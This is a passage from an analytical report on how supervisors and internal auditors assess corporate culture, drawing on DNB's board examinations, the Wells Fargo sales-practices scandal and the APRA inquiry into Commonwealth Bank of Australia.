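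Observation can also miss disagreement. Some senior executives told DNB in interviews that they objected to a colleague's direction but had never said so, in one case because the colleague "simply never listens". An observer in the boardroom would have seen agreement. DNB calls this pattern covert opposition, and finding it depends on noticing a difference between what executives say in interviews and how they act in the boardroom.

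### From notes to a judgment

DNB reconciles its examiners' impressions in five steps. First, each interviewer sorts the findings alone, under the four themes, and marks behavior that recurs. This presumably keeps the most confident member of the team from shaping everyone's notes. Second, the team compares its findings and accepts a conclusion only if several instruments support it. Third, the team has its findings questioned by colleagues who took no part in the examination and by staff from the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets, the country's other financial supervisor. Examiners have to explain which facts and assumptions they relied on. Fourth, the team reaches its final assessment. Fifth, outsiders challenge that assessment again.

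DNB accepts that its examinations are not scientific and that an examiner's profession, age and life experience affect how he or she interprets behavior. Its main reply to the criticism that such judgments are subjective is that perceptions are proper evidence, because people act on how they see a situation, whether or not they see it correctly. A director who believes that objections are unwelcome will stay silent even if the chairman would have liked to hear them.

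The argument is a reason to collect perceptions, but it is not evidence that DNB interprets them correctly. The instruments are also less independent than their number suggests. The same directors fill in the self-assessments and answer the interview questions. The observers usually enter the boardroom after the interviews, so they may see what they expect to see. This is confirmation bias, one of the biases DNB looks for in boards. DNB could reduce the problem by sending two observers who know nothing about the interviews and reporting how often their notes agree. The documents are the most independent source, which is another reason to center an examination on a documented decision.

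DNB's final assessment is red, orange or green. Red calls for changes at short notice and formal action. Orange calls for changes over a longer period, and DNB explains what it expects. Green requires no intervention. The colors are supposed to reflect risk, but DNB also rates a board red when it cannot question its own beliefs and does not recognize its risky behavior. This makes some sense because directors who see no problem are unlikely to fix it. But a board that disagrees because the examiners are wrong could look much the same, and its objections might count against it. An auditor who copied the scale would do better to rate the behavior and the board's response separately.

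### Feedback and the power to act

DNB issues confidential reports, but it prefers to deliver its message in what it calls a "challenging dialogue" with the board. It believes directors change more readily when they feel a problem than when they read an analysis of it. At the feedback session, the team presents strengths and risks, explains which behavior it expects, and asks for measures, which the institution chooses itself. In follow-up meetings or examinations, DNB checks first whether the institution has done anything and then whether it worked.

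DNB can have executives replaced, which it describes as a last resort, and some examinations have led to the dismissal of directors. Its legal powers are less useful for ordinary weaknesses. The duty to keep operations sound does not specify how a chairman should respond to a junior colleague, and a firm could reasonably dispute whether awkward meetings endanger its solvency. DNB therefore relies largely on persuasion. *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), DNB's review of its work at banks since 2015, notes that open dialogue can conflict with the need to send a clear supervisory message, and that this sometimes makes institutions less willing to acknowledge risks.

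### Two banks over several years

In the same review, DNB describes two unnamed banks that it examined more than once. Both had repeatedly changed their structure, strategy and leadership, and both had problems with customer integrity. DNB observed that people at the top and further down rarely reflected on their own conduct and tended to look elsewhere for the causes of problems. Some teams did not feel safe enough to make mistakes and learn from them. Managers rushed into solutions, and unfinished changes piled up.

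DNB recommended that senior managers set a better example and encourage feedback from employees. It wanted employees to discuss among themselves what each reorganization required of their behavior. It also told both banks to examine the causes of problems before acting.

Later examinations found partial improvement. Bank A had held sessions in which its two boards discussed their own role when problems occurred, and it had worked on making teams feel safer. But a heavy workload and an emphasis on targets still drove people to act before they understood the problem, and some felt misunderstood by outsiders, especially DNB. Bank B had become more aware of the harm hasty action can do, and its executives increasingly acted as role models. But its managers still concentrated on tasks, left little room to talk about how people worked together, and often planned behavior changes as if installing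 a new system.

Repeated examinations are a strength because they can reveal that a problem has survived a change program. But the two cases are weak evidence that the method works, because DNB reports no incident rates, losses or survey scores from before and after, and it judged progress on its own recommendations. Some of the recommendations are also hard to test. For example, outsiders could disagree about whether managers set a better example. DNB required several other banks to analyze root causes thoroughly before presenting an action plan, which is easier to check.

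### Patterns at 19 banks

The 2023 review covers 19 banks, nine of them from outside the Netherlands. Since 2014, supervisors have also carried out these examinations at European level, and the Single Supervisory Mechanism, through which the European Central Bank and national authorities supervise euro area banks, has incorporated DNB's method. DNB warns that institutions can be compared only to a certain extent, because it tailors each examination to its context.

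About half of the banks overestimated their own risk culture. One management team thought it was "invincible" in risk management and hardly looked for improvements. At such banks, risk staff often joined decisions too late to influence them, or had to help the business side complete deals. If only senior managers at these banks had answered a questionnaire, the scores would probably have been excellent.

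At most of the banks, DNB found what it calls a short-term action reflex, a habit of fixing symptoms quickly without investigating the cause. In many of these organizations, senior managers saw employees who brought them problems as incompetent. Employees waited too long to raise disagreements, and the reports that reached the top were too positive, so asking for more reports would not have given the board a more accurate picture.

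DNB also found incentives that a review of pay would have missed. At one bank that officially prioritized risk management, executives gave attention to commercial successes but not to deals that staff had turned down as too risky, so employees inferred that commercial success mattered more.

Over half of the banks had boards with little cohesion, and almost a third had senior managers who struggled to handle conflict. Supervisory boards tended to step in late and replace one or two people, after which the problems usually returned. Two of the banks had similar visible problems, with slow decisions, rival subgroups and risk staff with too little say. The directors of one disagreed about the bank's purpose and how much weight control functions deserved, while those of the other disagreed about whether loyal veterans or newcomers should lead it. Those conflicts need different remedies, and indicators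 drawn from records would not have distinguished between them.

These fractions do not describe banks in general, because DNB chose most of the 19 on the basis of existing concerns. Like the IIA with its nine risk factors, DNB gives no figures for healthy organizations.

The evidence that examinations improve outcomes lacks a comparison group too. DNB finds that banks now give culture more systematic attention and that many have improved how they prepare decisions, for instance by recording the views of control functions. It also acknowledges that public expectations have pushed banks in this direction. An independent consultancy had earlier evaluated the program and found positive reactions among directors of nine institutions, experts and other stakeholders, but people can appreciate an examination that changes little. The individual findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot follow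 a named bank from diagnosis to result. (The Australian regulator's 2018 inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia, by contrast, ended in a public report.)

DNB thinks supervisors may make some of these patterns worse. A bank that receives detailed questions and urgent demands has a strong incentive to produce quick fixes, the habit DNB wants it to give up.

### What an internal auditor could copy

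Much of the method requires no legal power. An internal auditor can pick a past decision, read the papers, interview the participants separately about the same events, and compare their accounts with the minutes. Auditors can also sort their notes alone before discussing them, and ask people from outside the team to challenge the conclusions. A company that worries about deadlines could examine a decision to launch a product on time despite an objection. The auditor could establish who objected, who heard about the objection, and what the board knew when it decided.

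Observing meetings is harder. The auditor needs the board's permission and would be taking notes on the people to whom internal audit reports. A director who dislikes the notes may have a say in the auditor's budget or career. An outside psychologist could observe instead, but if the company's management hires and pays the psychologist, there is a similar conflict of interest.

Other parts of the method depend on DNB's position as a supervisor. It can examine an unwilling institution, insist on answers, return year after year, and compare its findings with those from other banks. If a board ignores the findings, DNB can take formal action and ultimately have directors replaced. An internal auditor who finds that the chief executive silences objections can report this to the board. If the board is part of the problem, the auditor has no one higher in the company to report to.

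## Sales targets and missed warning data at Wells Fargo

Even when a company's board is part of the problem, an auditor can still read the company's records. Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had years of behavioral indicators in its files before settlements in September 2016 revealed the scale of its fake-accounts scandal. Under pressure to meet sales goals, thousands of employees had opened accounts and moved customers' money without consent, and falsified personal details.

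Two investigations reconstructed what happened. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors and the law firm Shearman & Sterling, draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought cases against former executives, and its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) deals with two senior auditors. Neither source is neutral. The directors were judging a scandal that happened under their own oversight, and *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a critique on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, dismisses their work as an "in-house" analysis. The Comptroller decided the auditors' case and also runs the agency that charged them. The figures come mostly from the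 bank's own databases and deserve more trust than either account of who was to blame.

### How the targets worked

The misconduct took place in the Community Bank, the retail arm, which had over 6,000 branches. Its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and her planning chief, Matthew Raphaelson, set annual goals for the number of checking accounts, credit cards and other products sold. The goals usually rose each year. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because leadership expected only half the regions to meet them.

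Every region and branch received a share of the total, and the bank ranked people by how close they came to meeting it. A daily "Motivator" report listed sales rankings down to the district level. In Los Angeles, district managers in themed costumes formed a gauntlet and made each manager run through it to a whiteboard and report a sales figure. The head of the Arizona region held several calls a day about sales. Arizona rose from last place to first within two years, and Tolstedt held it up as a model. The Jump into January campaign, which began in 2003, set higher daily targets for January. Bankers listed friends and relatives to sell to, and often held back December's new accounts so they would count in January.

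The bonuses were small. In early 2012, a branch banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made about 11 could earn $500. Over some 63 working days, the two extra sales a day earned roughly $2 each. After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to sales, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing the goals. An auditor who looked only at bonuses might have missed this pressure. Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 files on employees who had left over sales misconduct, and found that these employees often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. The files were not a random sample, and people caught cheating have a reason to blame their managers, but other evidence the lawyers gathered supported the same conclusion.

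Opening unwanted accounts was a predictable response to the sales goals. For a banker three sales short late in the afternoon, winning a new customer may take weeks, but opening a second checking account for an existing customer takes little time and counts toward the goal. Five relatives of one branch manager had 81 accounts between them. The problem compounded because each year's goal started from the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody used.

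To analyze a target, an auditor can ask how many people can meet it honestly, what happens to those who miss it, and what the easiest way to hit it is. The people in charge at Wells Fargo were capable of this kind of analysis. In 2004 Tolstedt wrote to John Stumpf, who later became chief executive, that rewarding a team for sales per day alone was "asking for trouble". In 2012 Raphaelson quoted to the chief risk officer the investor Charlie Munger's saying that high goals increase the percentage of cheating.

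### The data the bank already had

The table lists records that the bank kept, with an innocent explanation for each. The ethics-line entry comes from the OCC, and the rest come from Wells Fargo's directors.

| Record | What it showed | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new accounts that customers put money into | About 90% in 2005, below 80% in 2012, above 95% by 2016 | Customers change their minds |
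| The same share in January | Below the monthly average in every year from 2008 | A sales campaign attracts less committed customers |
| Allegations of sales misconduct | 288 in the second quarter of 2007 and 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, almost three times as many per employee | Staff became more willing to report |
| Dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct | 61 and 447 in the same two quarters, four times as many per employee | Managers enforced the rules more strictly |
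| Staff turnover | At least 30% a year from 2011 to 2015, with a peak of 41% in the year to October 2012 | Shops lose staff just as fast |
| Ethics-line reports | In August 2013, the Community Bank had the most reports per 1,000 employees, mostly about sales | Staff there trusted the hotline |

Any one of these explanations could be true, but it is hard to believe that they all are. Greater willingness to report could explain the rise in allegations, but not why customers put money into fewer of their new accounts. If customers were changing their minds after opening accounts, that would explain the empty accounts but not the rise in dismissals.

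After the scandal, FTI Consulting, a data analysis firm hired by Shearman & Sterling, matched the records by place and date. The results make the innocent explanations even harder to accept. California and Arizona were among the five states with the most allegations per employee. They were also the centers of "simulated funding", in which an employee moved money into a new account to make it look as if the customer had used it. In January, when targets went up, more employees quit and customers funded fewer of their new accounts. An auditor could have made the same comparison years earlier with a spreadsheet. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' dashboard, the targets would be classed as the driver and most of these records as evidence of behavior.

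Auditors would still have needed to interpret the joined data carefully. The funding rate began to recover in 2013, but allegations peaked at the end of that year, when the Los Angeles Times had just exposed the practices and the bank was looking harder for them. Los Angeles and Orange County had the most suspected simulated funding per employee of any region, yet after 2009 the funding rate in Los Angeles was better than the bank's average, even when FTI left out the suspect accounts. An auditor who relied on the funding rate alone would have passed Los Angeles, even though it was at the center of the scandal.

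Falling numbers were also hard to interpret. In April 2015 Tolstedt told the board's risk committee that ethics-line allegations about sales quality had dropped by 10% in 2014. But the Community Bank had paused its proactive monitoring for sales misconduct from late 2013 into early 2014. When it looked for employees who had tampered with customers' phone numbers, it used a threshold of 50 changes in three months. In a separate decision, the OCC (2025) found that Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, had not disclosed its monitoring thresholds to examiners in 2015 and had given them inaccurate information about dismissals. A later settlement replaced that decision. An auditor who sees reported misconduct fall should first check whether the company has cut back its monitoring.

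### Why nobody joined the data

Wells Fargo's directors found that the human resources department held a lot of information on sales misconduct but had no way to combine it. Lawyers handled one lawsuit at a time. In June 2013, corporate risk staff suggested that the Community Bank examine whether high turnover was linked to poor-quality sales. The chief risk officer was dissatisfied with the Community Bank's next presentation to the risk management committee, in April 2014, because it did not describe the current state of the problem.

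Senior managers also took false reassurance from the dismissal rate. In late 2013 Stumpf learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of Community Bank employees each year for sales misconduct, and he concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. But the 1% included only the people the bank had caught, and the bank dismissed a different group each year. By March 2016 it had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years. The directors found no sign that Stumpf asked in 2013 or 2014 why the figure was so high.

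Wells Fargo prided itself on "cross-sell", the number of products per household, but this statistic did not help reveal the fake accounts. They badly harmed the customers involved but barely changed the average. Cross-sell stood at 6.16 in late 2013, and would have been 6.14 without any of the accounts that customers never funded.

The problem is easier to see in hindsight, but the bank's investigations unit recognized it twelve years early. In August 2004, the unit reported that cases of staff "gaming" the sales system had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. It concluded that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs. It also noted that two other banks had significantly reduced dismissals for gaming by revising their incentive programs, and recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or dropping its sales goals. The unit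 was then part of internal audit, and the chief auditor received the report. The directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up.

### Indicators that do not depend on asking staff

Tom Reader and Alex Gillespie, psychologists at the London School of Economics, call measures of this kind unobtrusive indicators of culture, which researchers take from existing data instead of surveying employees. Wells Fargo shows why they are useful. Its employee surveys were positive, and Stumpf treated them as evidence that Tolstedt was a good leader. But in some years four in ten employees left, and the surveys did not include people who had left. The directors later concluded that the favorable headline results had contributed to the bank's failure to understand the problem.

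However, these figures, like the IIA's nine risk factors, come from a failure, so they can't show how often healthy firms have similar numbers. In 2010 the Community Bank lost 33% of its tellers and 27% of its personal bankers, compared with 28% and 23% at other financial companies. An auditor who treated gaps of that size as proof of a bad culture would probably misjudge many ordinary banks. Turnover was informative at Wells Fargo because it changed with the sales campaigns.

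### What internal audit tested

The bank's auditors reviewed the handling of sales misconduct one process at a time. In April 2011 they rated the group that monitored unethical selling "Effective", with a score of four out of five. In December 2013, two months after the first newspaper article, they gave the same rating to the team that researched allegations. They explained to the directors' lawyers that the process identified violations, investigated them and led to the dismissal of those responsible. They were also reassured that the process had prompted the investigation in Los Angeles.

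By that logic, more cheating was further proof that the controls worked, because it led to more dismissals. The auditors tested whether the bank caught employees who cheated, but nobody examined why so many did. The auditors regarded root causes as the business's responsibility.

In a 2012 audit of pay, auditors concluded that the incentive plans adequately balanced the emphasis on sales with customer service and sales quality. They had relied mainly on the plan documents and had not interviewed any bankers. According to the OCC, Paul McLinko, the audit director for the Community Bank, later admitted that he had never told his team to test whether the sales goals were reasonable.

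The auditors also rated the Community Bank's culture, as "Strong" for both 2013 and 2014 and "Satisfactory" for 2015. Their evidence included the standing of the risk function, attendance at committee meetings and the tone at the top. At the time, they had figures on sales misconduct that were more solid than anything in the ratings. The ratings were arguably an early attempt at something difficult, and auditors did tell the directors' lawyers that culture was "squishy".

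The OCC found that no audit from 2014 to 2016 used the most obvious test, which was to sample new branch accounts and check whether customers had asked for them. In 2014, the auditors covered telephone and online sales. A 2015 audit of account opening was supposed to include sales practices, but McLinko approved dropping them from its scope that October. The board's audit committee still read in November, and again in February 2016, that the audit would focus on "account-opening and sales practices". McLinko also told his team that he wanted the Community Bank's leaders to see the auditors as partners, which the OCC cited as evidence that he had lost his independence.

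David Julian had been Wells Fargo's chief auditor since 2012. When the settlements became public in September 2016, he wrote in an email that he would have liked to say the auditors had tested for such activity in the Community Bank, but "I don't think we did."

### The case against the chief auditor

The OCC charged Julian in January 2020 and initially sought a $2 million penalty. After a 38-day hearing, an administrative judge recommended $7 million. The acting Comptroller imposed that amount in January 2025 and fined McLinko $1.5 million. The Comptroller found that Julian had recklessly failed to plan audits of a risk he knew about, given the board misleadingly positive reports, and not raised sales problems when a committee considered adjusting executives' pay for risk.

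Julian contested nearly all of it. He argued that only the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards applied to him, and that his expert had shown he met them. The Comptroller replied that those are baseline standards, and that auditors at a large bank must also meet the OCC's stricter ones. Julian also argued that, while the controls were changing, he had properly used "business monitoring", which follows a unit's risks without testing its controls. The Comptroller answered that this could not justify leaving a high-risk area unaudited for years.

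Julian's best argument was that the board already knew about the risk. Sales practices had been on its list of noteworthy risks since early 2014, and he saw no benefit in repeating the warning. The board did have that list, but it didn't have the auditors' own opinion. In October 2015 the auditors privately concluded that the bank's management of sales practices needed improvement, and the OCC found that Julian did not tell the board. In a 2018 sworn statement, he also agreed that audit had not done enough, based on what he knew by then. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he says he made that statement "with the benefit of hindsight".

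In April 2025, three months after the decision, both auditors settled with the OCC (2025), Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000. They also accepted personal cease-and-desist orders, and their appeal ended. The payments totaled less than 2% of the original penalties, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. That last case was against Russ Anderson, whom the acting Comptroller had fined $10 million. In October 2025, the OCC agreed to a consent order with no fine, which replaced the earlier order, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025). An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that all its actions had been "warranted and fully supported".

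The OCC therefore has no open cases against the bank's former executives in 2026. No appeals court ruled on the findings before the settlements, so the auditors' legal responsibility is less clear than the January 2025 decision suggested. The gap in the audit plan is much better established, because Julian acknowledged it in writing.

### When an indicator becomes a target

The funding rate began as a way to measure the quality of sales. From 2010 the Community Bank could cut district managers' incentive pay if their rate fell below 85%, and by the end of 2013 the rate also affected the pay of branch bankers. Measures tend to lose their value once they become targets, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

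Wells Fargo's directors describe several ways employees met the funding requirement. Some deposited their own money and then withdrew it, and others moved a customer's savings from one account to another. At one point an account needed $100 to count as funded. The accounting firm PwC later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that may have involved simulated funding. The head of the Arizona region found a legal way around the measure, advising a district manager to keep branches above the required 87.5% but not to aim for 100%, because they would miss sales.

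Some employees also manipulated customer surveys by entering false phone numbers or their own email addresses, so that the bank could not reach customers who might give a less than perfect score. One branch manager's scheme led to the deletion of at least 192 phone numbers. In May 2015, management reported 230 dismissals to the board's risk committee. Of these, 70% involved changed phone numbers and 30% simulated funding, both ways of cheating on measures meant to reveal bad selling.

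A month earlier, Tolstedt had told the same committee that 93% of branches were "Acceptable" on a report card that combined funding with signatures and other signs of quality. The card had counted toward district managers' incentive pay since the end of 2013. Some of the improvement was probably real, because suspected simulated funding had been falling since late 2013 and the bank had lowered its goals. But the card alone could not show how much of the improvement came from better selling rather than from employees getting better at cheating.

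However, gaming a target leaves traces. The Los Angeles investigation began in September 2013 because analysts noticed unusual patterns of funding and phone number changes. Faking a deposit is easier than faking a customer who still uses the account six months later. Auditors can therefore keep some indicators out of bonus plans, change which ones they check, and compare each rewarded measure with another that nobody has a reason to manipulate. They can then investigate when only the rewarded measure improves.

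## The 2018 inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Auditors at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, found many of its most serious problems, whereas Wells Fargo's auditors did not test for the worst misconduct at their bank. The Commonwealth Bank auditors reported the problems to the board's audit committee, but managers left them unsolved for years. In 2018 a public inquiry used the record of these findings and delays, along with pay data, committee papers and interviews, to reach conclusions about the bank's culture.

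### The panel and its access

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds, announced the inquiry in August 2017. Earlier that month AUSTRAC, which enforces anti-money-laundering laws, had taken the bank to court. The bank had also sold credit card insurance to people who could not claim on it, used an outdated definition of a heart attack in its life insurance, and charged for financial advice it never gave.

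APRA appointed a panel of three: John Laker, who had chaired APRA until 2014; Jillian Broadbent, a company director and former banker; and Graeme Samuel, who had chaired the competition regulator. APRA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman supplied the staff. The panel was therefore more independent of the bank than of APRA. Laker had run APRA during part of the five years under review, and the terms of reference did not cover APRA's supervision of the bank.

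*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) drew on more than 10,000 documents, including board papers, audit reports and emails. The inquiry team interviewed over 90 current and former directors and employees, and picked about 110 managers at random for focus groups. It also sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 of the bank's roughly 51,000 employees, all in its upper layers, and around 6,000 answered.

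### From committee papers to culture

The panel assumed that drivers such as pay and leadership shape shared beliefs, that beliefs shape behavior, and that behavior produces outcomes. It mostly had to infer beliefs from records, as it did when it examined the controls against money laundering.

The bank's auditors issued three "red" reports, their most serious grade, on these controls between 2013 and 2016. They noted in the second that work on one problem had not progressed since the first because nobody was responsible for it. The third report listed repeat problems that managers had not properly fixed.

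Laker and colleagues used the papers of the board's committees as evidence of behavior. Audit committee members did not routinely receive or ask for the red reports, and relied on a summary. The executives responsible did not normally have to appear and explain themselves. The audit committee discussed the second report in August 2015 but did not formally alert the board's risk committee, whose papers first reflected the seriousness of the matter in November 2016.

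In interviews, directors and senior managers described the audit committee as "slick" and "world class", and the committee said it had a "light hand on the tiller". The panel concluded that years of financial success had made the board complacent.

Another investigator could check the first two steps against the same papers. The last step is an inference, but a reasonable one, because directors worried about the committee's work would presumably have asked to see the full reports. Deference could also be part of the explanation, since the committee's chair was a recognized expert who met the auditors before each meeting, and the other members may have left the subject to the chair.

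### Known problems that stayed open

How quickly managers fix audit issues is a behavioral indicator that any internal audit function can calculate from its own files. In October 2017, according to Laker and colleagues, managers had extended the deadline at least twice for more than a quarter of the serious issues still open from the bank's worst audits. Serious issues took 275 days to resolve, up from 200 three years earlier. The auditors also reviewed issues that business units had closed in the first half of 2016 and found that 12% still carried some of the original risk.

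The credit card insurance was one of the issues that managers closed too early. In April 2015 the auditors found that the bank had sold it to about 64,000 unemployed customers, who could not claim for losing a job. For online sales, managers added a warning to the fine print. The audit committee heard in February 2016 that the issue was closed. Eighteen months later, the securities regulator announced that the bank would refund 65,000 customers more than A$10 million. An auditor who only counted closed issues would have recorded a success, so auditors also need to retest a sample of closed issues.

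The delay was partly due to a growing number of issues to resolve. The chief executive had run a campaign called SpeakUP to encourage staff to report risks, and in 2017 the auditors noted that material issues had risen by 44% in 11 months. But managers had often known about a problem long before an auditor, a regulator or a journalist prompted them to act on it. Staff in the focus groups generally felt safe raising issues but were much less sure that anyone would resolve them, so a board that watched only the speak-up figures would have thought the culture was improving.

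### Weak challenge

The bank's executive committee met every week, but its members described it to Laker and colleagues as an "advisory panel" to the chief executive. Executives ran their own divisions and seldom questioned how others ran theirs. The credit card insurance stayed on sale until March 2018 partly because the division that issued it and the division that sold it disagreed, and the committee had no mandate to settle the disagreement. Some directors found it "intimidating" to challenge such a clever and optimistic group of executives.

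The panel attributed much of this to the bank's success in becoming more collegial. Before 2011 its divisions had competed fiercely with each other, and the next chief executive changed that. Several interviewees said that by 2018 colleagues took serious criticism as a failure to collaborate.

The panel's survey also found that a relatively high number of staff agreed that people at the bank often get defensive when colleagues challenge their views. Of all the questions, this one's results differed most from those of the bank's internal survey, which had asked something similar. The wording may explain the difference, but staff may also have been franker with outsiders.

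The auditors did not always press their case either. In 2015 the chief executive asked them and the risk function whether any significant exposure needed more money. The auditors had already issued their first red report on money laundering controls, and they listed those controls among the areas management could consider. But they advised that no additional initiative was critical, and the board left the budget unchanged.

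### What failures cost executives

The panel's clearest numbers were about pay. An executive's pay was roughly one-third salary, one-third short-term bonus and one-third long-term bonus. From 2015, everyone eligible for a short-term bonus received a separate risk rating, which the bank called the "risk gate opener". Employees usually rated themselves first, and their managers reviewed the result. A rating of "fully met" left the bonus unchanged, "partially met" allowed the manager to reduce it, and "not met" cancelled it. The board made the decision for top executives.

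Laker and colleagues asked for the data on how the bank had used these ratings.

| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who fell short on risk but kept their whole bonus | 457 | 382 |
| Staff who lost some or all of it | 281 | 1,027 |
| Share who kept it all | 62% | 27% |

In 2015/16, 207 of the 281 bonus reductions were 10% or less. Only 74 of the 738 people the bank judged to have fallen short, or one in ten, lost more than 10% of their bonus. At the level of general manager and above, nobody with a "partially met" rating lost anything through the risk gate, although auditors and APRA were both reporting weak controls that year. A 10% cut to a top executive's short-term bonus would have reduced total pay by only about 3%, because the bonus made up a third of it.

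In November 2016 a committee of senior managers considered who should lose pay because the bank had failed to send required transaction reports to AUSTRAC. The committee heard that the executives responsible had left and that few records remained. It settled on a proposal to reinforce accountability in future.

In early August 2017, the board's pay committee rated the whole top team "partially met". It proposed cutting their short-term bonuses by 10%, with further cuts of 10% to 25% for specific failures, including those in money laundering controls. The chief executive would still have received a bonus worth about 85% of salary. AUSTRAC then announced its lawsuit, and the board cut the whole team's short-term bonuses to zero.

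The controls were no worse after the announcement than before it. The board did learn from the lawsuit how seriously the authorities took the matter, but the panel thought the pay committee had already known enough to justify larger cuts. The panel inferred that the board reacted to events rather than to risk, and that bonuses were in danger of becoming an entitlement. The bank said it was reluctant to cut pay without evidence of malfeasance because its staff generally meant well. Nearly 80% of the senior leaders the panel interviewed about culture also mentioned good intent.

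More than 90% of staff surveyed agreed that their objectives encouraged them to manage risk well, but only about half agreed that the bank penalized people for taking unacceptable risks that led to a sale or saved money.

The bank's New Zealand subsidiary had shown that penalties were possible. After one risk failure, it cut a general manager's bonus to zero and reduced the pay of its own leadership team and of people who could have spotted the problem earlier. But APRA had reviewed pay at other large financial firms and found that they also rarely cut individual executives' pay. Weak penalties may well have made the bank's problems worse, but they can't explain why it had more scandals than its peers, if it did.

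### How to analyze incentives

An auditor can turn the panel's work on pay into a general procedure:

1. List the organization's stated values and what it promises to do when someone breaches them. Commonwealth Bank named accountability as one of its five values, and warned staff that exceeding their authority could cost them their bonus.
2. List what pay and promotion reward, with the weight of each measure. In 2017 the bank raised the weight of financial results in the chief executive's short-term bonus from 40% to 60%, after shareholders had rejected its previous pay report.
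3. List the failures of the past few years, using records that the pay committee does not write, such as audit reports, regulators' letters and customer refunds.
4. Identify who was in charge at the time of each failure. Recompute their awards under the rules as written, compare the results with what they received, and check who was later promoted.
5. Look for failures that cost nobody anything, for penalties that reached only junior staff, and for penalties that came only after a lawsuit or a news story.

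The third step has to come before the fourth because an auditor can't tell a well-run company from a negligent one by bonus records alone. Both will have few penalties, so the auditor first needs an independent list of failures.

At the hypothetical pump maker, the auditor would look up the plant manager's bonus for the quarter in which nine batches shipped without a test. If the shipments added $20,000 to the bonus and the missing tests did not reduce it, the auditor knows that the company rewarded the manager for shipping untested batches, even if everyone there says safety comes first.

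The data an auditor needs may not exist. Commonwealth Bank could not give the panel some of the figures it requested, and could supply others for only one year. Laker and colleagues found no evidence that the board had ever asked for these figures. An auditor should report missing data as a finding, because a board that has never counted the penalties can't know whether its rule works.

The procedure shows what the organization rewards, but not how strongly people respond. At Wells Fargo, fear of dismissal mattered more than the small bonuses attached to sales quotas. Heavier penalties are also not always better, because employees who expect to lose money over a mistake have a reason to hide it. The panel therefore put most of the burden on executives, who are accountable for their areas, and wanted them to encourage staff to raise concerns.

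### Earlier warnings, and the repairs

Much of the inquiry's diagnosis was available years earlier. In 2014 The Ethics Centre, an outside body helping the bank with its values program, reported that the bank referred to its values when it was convenient. In December 2015 APRA told the bank that its system for managing operational risk was not effectively identifying or addressing significant risks. The bank accepted several specific criticisms but rejected the general criticism. The panel brought these findings together and published them, but only after customers had lost money and AUSTRAC had sued.

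APRA responded to the report by adding A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital (APRA, 2018). The bank kept the money but had to hold it as a buffer until it had dealt with the panel's recommendations to APRA's satisfaction. It also gave APRA an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise to make the changes. Under the undertaking, the bank had 60 days to agree a plan that named the executives accountable for each action, and an independent reviewer would report to APRA every three months (Commonwealth Bank, 2018).

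Appointing the reviewer was a sensible response to the bank's habit of closing issues before it had fixed them. After 13 reports from the reviewer, Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced that it had completed the plan, three and a half years after the inquiry. Completing 35 recommendations is good evidence of effort, but to find out whether the culture had changed, an auditor would want to repeat the 2018 survey and recalculate the bonus figures.

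### What 36 boards thought of themselves

In June 2018 APRA asked the boards of 36 banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against the panel's findings. It deliberately let each board choose its own method, and treated that choice as a sign of how seriously the board took the task.

APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) reports the results. Some boards copied the inquiry's methods, using case studies, interviews and staff surveys. A small number treated the self-assessment as a formality and argued that the inquiry's findings could not apply to a firm of their size or type. The pay consultancy Guerdon Associates puts that group at six to eight firms in *APRA’s findings on boards’ self-assessment of governance, accountability and culture* (2019).

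In their self-assessments, almost all the institutions admitted to some weaknesses, most of which their leaders already knew about. The sections on pay usually covered how the bonus scheme was designed but rarely whether it worked, and the sections on culture often offered little evidence. Many boards also described themselves as respected and suitably challenging, with a good tone from the top, and APRA suspected that this showed a blind spot. Commonwealth Bank's board had apparently shared it, since its annual self-assessments had repeatedly found that the audit committee worked well.

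Most institutions also denied that they were complacent, insular or too collegial. These denials are weak evidence either way, because an institution without those faults would deny them too. APRA's suspicion is more convincing where a board praised its own oversight and, in the same document, listed problems it had known about for years.

An outside review of APRA, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2019) reproduces, recommended that firms repeat the exercise every two years. It also recommended that APRA develop better tools of its own, including tools for judging boards and senior managers. APRA has since surveyed employees of the firms it supervises about risk culture and compared the answers across firms.

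### Westpac and ANZ

Two more large banks have since given APRA undertakings about their culture. Westpac did so in December 2020, after an APRA investigation, and took almost five years to complete the work. In October 2025, APRA announced that it would remove the last A$500 million of Westpac's additional capital requirement (APRA, 2025).

ANZ's problems lasted longer. APRA required the bank to hold an additional A$500 million of capital in 2019 and raised the amount to A$750 million in 2024 and A$1 billion in April 2025. That month it also accepted a court-enforceable undertaking over weaknesses in ANZ's non-financial risk management and risk culture (APRA, 2025). An independent review of ANZ's markets business had found poor leadership, inconsistent governance and a reactive risk culture, according to InvestorDaily's *ANZ’s $1bn wake-up call* (2025). The panel had also used the word "reactive"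 about Commonwealth Bank in 2018.

The capital requirement may have been too small to force a change. ANZ (2025) put the effect of the latest A$250 million on its main capital ratio at 0.05 percentage points, so the full A$1 billion would come to about 0.2 points.

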